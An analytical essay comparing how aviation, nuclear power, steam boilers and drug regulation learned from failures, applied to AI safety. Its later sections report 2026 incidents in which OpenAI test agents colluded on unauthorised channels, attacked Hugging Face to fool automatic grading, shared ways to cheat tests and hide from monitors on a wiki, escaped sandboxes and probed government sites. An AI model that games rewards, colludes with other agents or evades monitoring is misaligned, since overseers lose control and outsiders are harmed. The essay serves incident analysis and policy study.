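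Concorde, the supersonic airliner, broke with this tradition. It flew for 24 years without a fatal accident, but the fleet made only about 50,000 flights in its whole career. By the 3/n rule, a clean record over that many flights could not rule out a rate of 60 crashes per million flights, which is worse than that of the jets of 1959. In July 2000 a tyre burst on take-off from Paris, debris ruptured a fuel tank, and everyone on board died. One crash is too few to give a reliable rate, but Downer is right that the clean record had been very weak evidence of safety.

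Reactors are in a similar position. Only about 400 were operating in 2011, of several basic types, and builders adapt even reactors of the same type to local conditions. To show that a meltdown happens less than once in 10,000 years of operation, 400 reactors would have to run for 75 years without one. Ten reactors of the same design would need 3,000 years. Downer concludes that nuclear regulators really do depend on tests and calculations, which can't support such confidence. He wants governments to prepare for meltdowns instead of dismissing them as too improbable, and perhaps to reconsider nuclear power altogether, although closing reactors has its own drawbacks.

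### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to relieve pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

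The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor by the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that other operators needed clearer instructions, but the company did not send any out before the Three Mile Island accident.

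The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, had a design that Western countries did not use for power stations. Its reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam, and inserting its control rods could briefly increase the power before reducing it. Soviet engineers had noticed this second effect at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had properly explained the danger to Chernobyl's operators. After the disaster, engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type.

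At Fukushima in Japan, an earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The designers had provided several generators but put many of them in basements, where one flood could disable them together. Floodwater had already knocked out safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, and the French had strengthened their defences.

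These accidents only partly support Downer. As he says, nuclear experts dismissed Chernobyl and Fukushima as irrelevant to other designs, and that was fair for Chernobyl's control rods. But each accident followed a relevant warning. Two of the warnings came from reactors of a similar design, and the third, the French flood, was relevant to any plant near water. At all three plants, people either did not know a lesson that others had already learned or had failed to act on it.

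American power companies responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and INPO circulates reports of incidents. The companies' chief executives hear the grades in front of one another, and the industry's insurer uses them in setting premiums. Unplanned shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to less than one by the late 1990s, though the government also tightened its rules in those years, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent acid from eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, where only a thin inner lining was still holding back the pressure when workers found the hole in 2002.

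Power companies supported INPO because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, sees the same shared risk among AI companies and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. AI companies do share this risk, but they compete for the same customers, whereas American power companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another. INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like, and nobody has comparable experience of running the newest AI models.

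### The 737 MAX

Aviation's method can fail when a new design differs from an old one more than it seems to. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and earlier versions had an excellent record. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, the company added software that could push the nose down without any pilot action. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive retraining, so Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the changes as minor.

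Two crashes followed. On 29 October 2018, a MAX less than three months old crashed after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 (Daniels, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*, 2020). In both cases, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the software and the crew could not overcome it (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Boeing 737 MAX*, 2024).

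The process for correcting faults worked after the first crash, but too slowly to prevent the second. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the nose pitched down by itself, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the MAX for 21 months (Sterman and Quinn, 2023, *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters*).

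The point that Ord and his colleagues made about safety calculations also applies to safety records. Suppose an old design crashes once in 10 million flights. The new version will probably be just as safe, but there is a 5 percent chance that a change has introduced a fault that causes a crash once in 100,000 flights. The chance of a crash on any given flight is then

0.95 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/100,000 ≈ 6/10,000,000

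This is six times the old rate, and most of it comes from the small chance that the old design's record no longer applies. A regulator therefore learns more by studying what changed in the new design than by collecting more data on the old one.

The FAA had delegated much of this checking to Boeing. *Boeing 737 Max* (Stubblefield, 2026) attributes such delegation to technical industries outpacing their regulators' knowledge. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer adds that no rule can specify exactly when a design has changed enough to count as new, which leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement. He regards the MAX's faults as avoidable errors and a sign that Boeing had become less willing to make the expensive, cautious choices that earned its reputation.

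### Normal accidents and their critics

The American sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity, much as the light at Three Mile Island misled the operators. The book applies the theory to nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, weapons and banking, among other systems.

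Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Staff in these organisations trained constantly and checked one another's work. In a crisis, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. People also got credit for admitting mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on a carrier's deck, where an engine might suck it in. His commanders sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and commended him the next day.

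The two theories conflict less than their supporters once thought. Perrow's critics showed that organisation makes a large difference. Airliners strongly support their case, because they are complex and tightly coupled yet very safe. But aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers repeat similar operations thousands of times with equipment they understand. When Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's account better. Nobody could practise a nuclear war, and secrecy and loyalty had discouraged people from reporting problems.

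*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes epistemic accidents, which careful staff may also be unable to prevent. They occur when engineers reasonably believe something false about their design, as de Havilland's engineers did about fatigue. Downer argues that such accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems. Engineers can also learn more from them than from Perrow's coincidences, because a false belief will keep causing accidents until someone corrects it.

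### Does experience carry over between AI models?

AI models change as much as experimental aircraft, but people use them far more than they use airliners. In November 2026 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks. Developers usually replace their leading models within months, though not every release replaces the one before. The new models can do things the old ones could not, so an old model's good record is weak evidence about its successor.

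Heavy use partly makes up for this. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 had one conversation in a week and a certain fault never appeared, the 3/n rule would put the fault's rate below 6 per billion conversations. No aircraft could produce that much evidence in a week. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once in simulated tasks. Butler and Finelli noted that fast testing could in principle establish very high reliability for software that rarely receives inputs in real use. But they also pointed out that somebody has to check each answer, which is often slower than producing it. This is a serious obstacle with AI.

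A conversation counts as a trial only if the fault could have appeared in it and somebody would have noticed. Suppose a model has a billion conversations but could have done serious damage without anyone stopping it in only 300 of them. If it behaved well in all 300, the evidence rules out only failure rates above 1 percent in such conversations. Attackers may also trigger a fault far more often than ordinary users do.

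Developers also have to gather evidence of safety again for each new model. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in 100 million tasks, and customers give a model 10 million tasks a day. It would take about 30 days without that failure to rule out a fault this common with 95 percent confidence. A developer that replaces the model after seven weeks would get less than three weeks of use from it after reaching that point, and one that replaces it after three weeks would never reach it.

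How well experience with earlier AI models applies to new ones depends on what stays the same. Developers still train new models in much the same way as old ones, so many faults recur, including flattery. The tests for flattery that OpenAI added after its 2025 update can be useful for any later model that learns from people's approval. Such knowledge about methods, like the lesson that aircraft structures should survive a crack, probably carries over better than knowledge about one model's quirks.

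But developers usually can't change one part of a model in isolation, the way an engineer can change a window, because training adjusts parameters that affect many kinds of behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. So after fixing a fault, developers need to test much more than the behaviour they meant to change. Using a second model to check the first helps less if both learned from similar data, because they may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

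Fixes reach AI users much faster than they reach airlines. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within about 24 hours of deciding to, while airlines waited 21 months to fly the MAX again. Faults also spread faster, since a bad update can reach every user in a day or two, whereas Boeing delivered the MAX one aircraft at a time. A fast repair helps only if the developer has found the cause. De Havilland changed the Comet in many ways within ten weeks of the Elba crash, but none of the changes addressed the fault.

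Higgins proposes that AI companies, regulators and researchers set up a body like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, to which users could report unsafe answers from any company's product. This would help with faults that recur across models, and with cases like that of the ridge near Washington, where one company knew of a danger and others did not. It would help less with a fault that exists in only one new model.

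Developers and their customers could also copy aviation's caution about new designs. A hospital or a power company could keep using a model with a long record while its successor was used in work where mistakes do less harm, to build up a record of its own. Airliners similarly adopted electronic controls only after decades of military use. The customer would have to do without the newest abilities, and the developer would have to keep the old model available. With an open-weight model, the customer can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but must then find and fix the faults itself.

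## Do failures lead to corrections? Steam boilers and AI incidents

People can survive a failure, notice it and understand it, and still do nothing about it. Steam boiler explosions in the United States were impossible to overlook, yet Americans took almost a century to agree on a standard for building safe boilers.

### Steamboats and the Acts of 1838 and 1852

A boiler holds water under pressure, well above its ordinary boiling point. If the metal ruptures, much of the water turns to steam at once and expands violently. On American river steamboats, passengers ate and slept near several boilers.

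In 1816 a boiler on the steamboat Washington exploded on the Ohio River and killed several people. John Burke's history *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) gives an official estimate that 233 steamboat explosions had killed about 2,560 people by the end of 1848.

Disagreement about what caused the explosions explains some of the early delay. Some engineers thought that overheated boilers broke water down into hydrogen, which then ignited. Others blamed drunken or reckless crews. In 1830, after an explosion near Memphis killed at least 50 people, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. The institute's experimenters ruled out the hydrogen theory. They reported in 1836 that ordinary faults such as low water, poor metal and badly designed safety valves could explain the explosions, and they drafted a law with specific remedies.

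Congress passed a much weaker law in July 1838, a few months after the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati and killed more than 100 people. Owners had to have their boilers inspected twice a year and employ skilled engineers, but the Act didn't say how to test a boiler or what an inspector or engineer had to know. It relied heavily on liability, by having courts treat an explosion as evidence of negligence. Many members of Congress doubted that the Constitution let them regulate private boats in any detail, and owners argued that the fear of losing a boat was incentive enough. Some 70 explosions killed about 625 people between 1841 and 1848.

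A second Act, in 1852, added most of what the first had left out. It set a maximum pressure and required a yearly water-pressure test at one and a half times the working pressure. Makers had to stamp their boiler plate so that inspectors could trace bad metal. Federal inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, investigated accidents and could revoke licences.

Louis Hunter, a historian of the western steamboats, put deaths from explosions at roughly 1,150 from 1848 to 1852 and 220 from 1854 to 1858. The law was probably not the only reason for this fall of about four fifths. Congress acted after an exceptionally deadly run of accidents, and deaths usually fall after such a run even without a new law. The new system also had gaps. In April 1865 the Sultana, an overcrowded steamboat with a hastily patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union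 soldiers on their way home from prison camps.

### Factory boilers and the code of 1914

The steamboat laws didn't apply to boilers on land, and most states didn't regulate them. Insurers did some of the inspecting instead. In 1866 a group of businessmen and engineers in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which spent much of its income on inspecting the boilers it insured. The company had good reason to inspect them carefully, because it paid for the damage when its inspectors missed a fault. But owners didn't have to buy insurance, and inspectors could find only visible faults.

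On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot up through the building, which collapsed and burned. Fifty-eight people died. The boiler's makers had formed its shell by overlapping the edges of the plates and riveting them together. A shell with an overlap isn't a perfect circle, so the metal beside the joint bends slightly each time the pressure rises. A crack had grown there, hidden under the overlap.

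Another shoe factory explosion followed in Lynn in 1906, and the next year Massachusetts set up a board to write rules for boilers. Other states started to write their own rules, which was a problem for boiler makers because a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911 to draft a single standard. Its 1914 code required a new boiler to be strong enough for about five times its working pressure and restricted overlapping joints to small boilers at low pressure. States and cities gradually wrote the code into law. Explosions became rare over the following decades, even though engineers used much higher pressures.

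The boiler code came 98 years after the explosion on the Washington. Ignorance of the main causes explains only about the first 20 years of that delay. After 1836, the obstacles were mostly doubts about who had the power to regulate, resistance from owners, and laws that covered only the kind of boiler involved in the latest publicized explosion. The strongest measures came when someone had already drafted a rule and the industry had its own reason to want one.

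### What organisations learn from

Organisations, as well as governments, have to respond to failures. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined attempts to launch rockets into orbit from 1957 to 2004. They calculated how a launch's chance of failure depended on earlier successes and failures. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and they retained what they learned from failures for longer. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned from it.

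Desai illustrated the last point with the space shuttle. In October 2002 a piece of insulation broke off during the launch of Atlantis and hit one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded and NASA kept flying. Two launches later, in January 2003, insulation struck the wing of Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. NASA then stopped flights for more than two years, and investigators made 29 recommendations.

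An experiment by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggests why people fail to learn from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. Every participant read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck, depending on the version. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one.

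How organisations explain a failure also affects what they learn. *Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, examined accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents than airlines whose errors all had similar causes. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that varied causes force managers to look further, while similar ones encourage a simple answer such as blaming the pilot. The effect was mainly at specialist airlines. Airlines with more complex operations learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

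These are correlations in industries where failures are hard to hide. It is obvious when a rocket fails to reach orbit, and the law requires airlines to report accidents. AI failures are often less obvious, so developers first have to discover them. Still, it is reasonable to predict from these studies that AI companies will respond strongly to embarrassing failures, weakly to harmless ones, and badly to any failure for which they have a convenient excuse.

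### Would a warning shot change AI policy?

People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years about whether a warning shot, meaning a serious but limited failure, would move governments to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one reason to doubt that AI incidents will lead to corrections in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In a 1960s experiment, psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know that it is acceptable to react, and that no event would do this for AI in time.

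Nate Soares based his argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) on the response to COVID-19. Whatever its origin, the pandemic showed how much damage a new virus can do, and many well-connected people wanted governments to prevent the next one. Yet two years later the United States had not even stopped funding gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Soares expected governments to do no better with AI, which involves a less familiar danger and richer companies.

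Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In February 2020 most officials were ignoring the virus. Within weeks they had closed much of the country, and Congress then spent trillions of dollars. He expected the US government to start taking AI seriously just as suddenly, although he thought it would respond mainly by taking charge of development.

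Both are right about COVID-19. The government responded to the emergency on a huge scale but did little about the risk of another one. President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, which weakens Soares's example a little, but by then more than five years had passed. The precedent suggests that governments will spend freely on an AI disaster already under way, but that is not much help if the disaster can't be stopped once it starts.

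The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a better precedent for optimists than COVID-19. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls. The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared oil spills with earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that such events change the political agenda much more when an organised group is ready to use them. In 1989, environmental groups were ready and a bill was half finished. But a ready solution isn't always enough. The Franklin Institute drafted a boiler law in 1836, and Congress took 16 years to pass one of similar strength.

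Who is right therefore depends partly on the kind of warning shot. An event is likely to change the law if it kills people, has an obvious culprit and points to a remedy somebody has already written, but probably not if experts interpret it in several ways and the public suffers little.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the first pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found when they investigated.

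OpenAI had given the agents a set of cybersecurity problems, some of them perhaps impossible. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR and Redwood, the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could fool it. Training had rewarded good scores, so the agents pursued the score instead of the task, which is a familiar kind of misalignment.

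The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. It later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

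OpenAI responded quickly once it knew. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good outputs, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also isolated its test environments more strictly and begun monitoring many runs it had not previously watched. If the monitoring system flags a likely serious violation and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

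Those changes are expensive, and they address the week in which nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack. But the 30-minute limit starts only when the system flags something, so it doesn't protect against activity the system misses. Much of the monitoring also relies on reading the model's written reasoning. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests of Astra, its next model, this reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. A correction that works on one model can therefore work less well on its successor.

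It is also hard to tell how much of the response was due to the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, but that the company denied the safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had separately decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, which committed it to pausing. If that account is right, a threshold written in advance caused part of the response that people would usually credit to the failure.

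### The second pause and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI agent working on an information-search test gained unauthorized internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced the August safeguards (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The company acknowledged a gap in its controls and stopped running its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

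This failure was much smaller than the one in July, with one agent involved instead of hundreds, and OpenAI published a report on it within five days. But the basic fault, an agent reaching the internet from a test that should have been sealed, was the same. The August changes seem to have helped OpenAI notice escapes more than prevent them.

OpenAI then changed its method to searching for faults before they cause harm, which is a better way to learn than waiting for the next escape. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, found and fixed several unknown flaws, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. How well this worked is uncertain, because METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the vulnerabilities they had themselves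 found in an earlier review, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

The incidents also affected what OpenAI released. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had been much of the problem in July, when agents behaved worst if given very hard problems and plenty of time.

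OpenAI released a successor seven weeks later and announced it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), covers the model's use inside the company as well as by customers. Its coverage of internal use matters because the failures of 2026 happened before release. Seven weeks is a long delay for this industry, but it is too short to show whether the new model is free of a fault that appears only in very long tasks.

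### What outsiders found

OpenAI disclosed some of the incidents promptly and others only after somebody else had found them. The table lists five.

| What OpenAI's agents did | When | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Used a German wiki to share ways of cheating on tests | about two months, including June | Reuters reported it in early September |
| Got into an Australian agency that held data on the national health scheme | June | The Australian government announced it on 23 September |
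| Attacked Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| Apparently tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange | mid-September | The research group Transluce reported it on 23 September |
| Reached a public chatbot from a restricted test | 20 September | OpenAI reported it on 25 September |

The wiki case most resembles a wasted warning. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, which traded advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent told the others where to continue. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, so the researchers inferred that the company had found out and stopped it. Nolan reports that OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives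 had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

OpenAI explained, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had historically treated misalignment as a research matter to be discussed in research publications. The Hugging Face case was different because outsiders had suffered a security breach, so the company followed the usual procedure for one. That distinction is understandable, but it means that OpenAI published the accident quickly and the near miss late, even though agents had coordinated to cheat in both cases. If OpenAI had studied and published the wiki case in June, other developers would have been warned before July, and its own staff might have read the early signals differently.

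Outsiders also dated the problem earlier than OpenAI did. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that Transluce found strong evidence of such hacking from March, whereas OpenAI had traced the precursors of the July attack back only to May. The Australian break-in happened in June, but OpenAI didn't tell the government until 10 September. Transluce also found that many of these agents had been doing ordinary data searches and turned to hacking when they couldn't find what they wanted. The July attack therefore can't be excused on the grounds that OpenAI had set the agents hacking problems. Haunschild and Sullivan found this kind of variety in causes useful to airlines.

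A later Transluce report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), described aggressive attempts to collect data from many federal and state sites. The researchers found no case in those records where agents reached anything that wasn't already public. OpenAI has reviewed its agents' past activity since July and, according to Reuters, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

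Nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered, but two independent searches can give an estimate. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a company finds 30 incidents, outsiders find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The outsiders have found a third of the company's incidents. If they found a third of all incidents, the total is about

(30 × 20) ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 different incidents, so about 20 are still missing. Ecologists use this method to count fish. It tends to underestimate the total when conspicuous cases are easier for both sides to find, as they probably are here. Even so, a regulator that received complete lists from developers could use it to judge how good their monitoring is, which nobody can do from a company's own list alone.

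Other developers had such problems too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports cyber incidents at every major AI company. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions Anthropic and cites Meta's disclosure that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system during outside testing.

### Laws on reporting and audits

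On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with six reports on unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. The scheme was a direct response to criticism over the wiki. Kahn describes a further report, on the September escape, that followed nine days later. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary scheme when disclosure starts to hurt it, and outsiders can't tell what it has left out.

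Existing laws would have made little difference. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the events of 2026. A lawyer might argue that the deception clause applied to what happened in July, but few would expect the wiki case to qualify.

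This narrowness also affects risk assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of critical safety incidents among the things that may inform its risk assessments, so the law adds less to them when fewer events count as critical.

The other laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in who checks the developer.

- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
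- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when.
- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

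TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that European reports go to officials, not the public. TNW also sees merit in OpenAI's complaint that no standard exists for misalignment without a security breach or measurable damage, since the wiki case doesn't fit cleanly into any of the European categories either. Aviation solved the equivalent problem by collecting reports of near misses as well as crashes. An AI rule could similarly require a report whenever an agent breaks out of a restricted environment or works with others to evade monitoring, whether or not anyone is harmed.

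Congress had passed no such rule by early December, though members had pushed for an "AI Kill Switch" bill since August. After the July attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. He promised hearings if the Democrats won the House, but the new Congress does not meet until January. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. State officials moved faster, with fifteen states demanding that OpenAI preserve evidence about the July attack and California's attorney general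 reportedly investigating it.

The response so far fits neither side of the warning-shot dispute very well. The company most directly involved paused twice within three months and delayed a product, and by the end of November two leading developers had proposed limits on their own industry. But the incidents had little influence on the state laws. California and New York had passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in the month of the attack, too soon for the attack to have had much influence. By early December Congress had had less than five months to respond, whereas the Oil Pollution Act came 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, so it is too early for Soares to claim that Congress has failed this test. Birkland's evidence suggests that a strong law is less likely because the incidents caused little visible harm to the public.

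### How the investigation compares with aviation

METR and Redwood's inquiry into the July attack was probably the closest thing to an accident investigation that AI has had. The researchers read the agents' own reasoning, which crash investigators can't do with pilots, and corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR praised OpenAI for setting an "excellent precedent" by sharing about 1,300 transcripts. In other respects, the inquiry was far weaker than an American airliner crash investigation.

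| | Crash of a US airliner | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | A federal board separate from the regulator | OpenAI |
| Period examined | As far back as the causes go | 7 to 13 July |
| Time with the evidence | Often a year or more | A few days at OpenAI's offices |
| Who can make other companies fix the fault | The Federal Aviation Administration | Nobody in the US |

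The scope excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, as well as the earlier months, when the same sort of behaviour had already appeared, as Transluce later showed. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the developers' goodwill for access and so have a reason not to press too hard. That dependence also means that the next developer can refuse to let them in. It doesn't show that these researchers held anything back, and their report was unflattering in places.

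Other companies also learn less from each failure than airlines do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew on 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's safety reports. That share more likely reflects how much Anthropic publishes than how badly its models behave. Companies shared two more incidents anonymously. METR found that the public accounts often contained too little information to judge an incident easily. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. The nuclear industry's inspection body began in much the same way, though the plants' insurer gave its grades some force.

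Audits could supply that force, but the history of boilers suggests that auditors need a safety standard to check against and a financial stake in finding faults. The inspectors of 1838 achieved little because Congress had not defined a safe boiler. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own policy would have a similar problem. The Hartford company's inspectors, by contrast, worked for a firm that lost money whenever they missed a fault. An auditor who depends on the developer for fees and access, and pays nothing after a failure, has more reason to overlook a serious fault than to report it.

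## What does advance restriction cost, and is it revised?

American boiler laws were too weak for most of a century. Laws can also be too strict, which legislators have more trouble noticing. Even so, some governments revised their restrictions within a few years, while others took decades.

### How medicines came to need approval

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which tastes sweet and is poisonous. The company checked the flavour but didn't test whether the mixture was safe, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required a safety test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

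Congress passed a new drug law the next year. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. The FDA could not demand proof that the drug worked, and companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision.

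Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that last rule. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, especially of the limbs, in about 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in late 1961. In the United States, the FDA's Frances Kelsey had held up approval because she thought the drug inadequately tested. But Seidman reports that by then more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets had gone to 1,200 American doctors. About 20,000 patients, at least 624 of them pregnant, received the tablets, and ten babies had deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

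In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's permission and the patients' consent before testing a drug on people, and to show by well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute (2024), cite two drug researchers who believe these rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. That is plausible, because the drug does little harm to the offspring of most laboratory rats and mice. But the rules on testing would probably have reduced the harm in the United States, since the ten affected mothers took tablets that doctors had handed out before approval.

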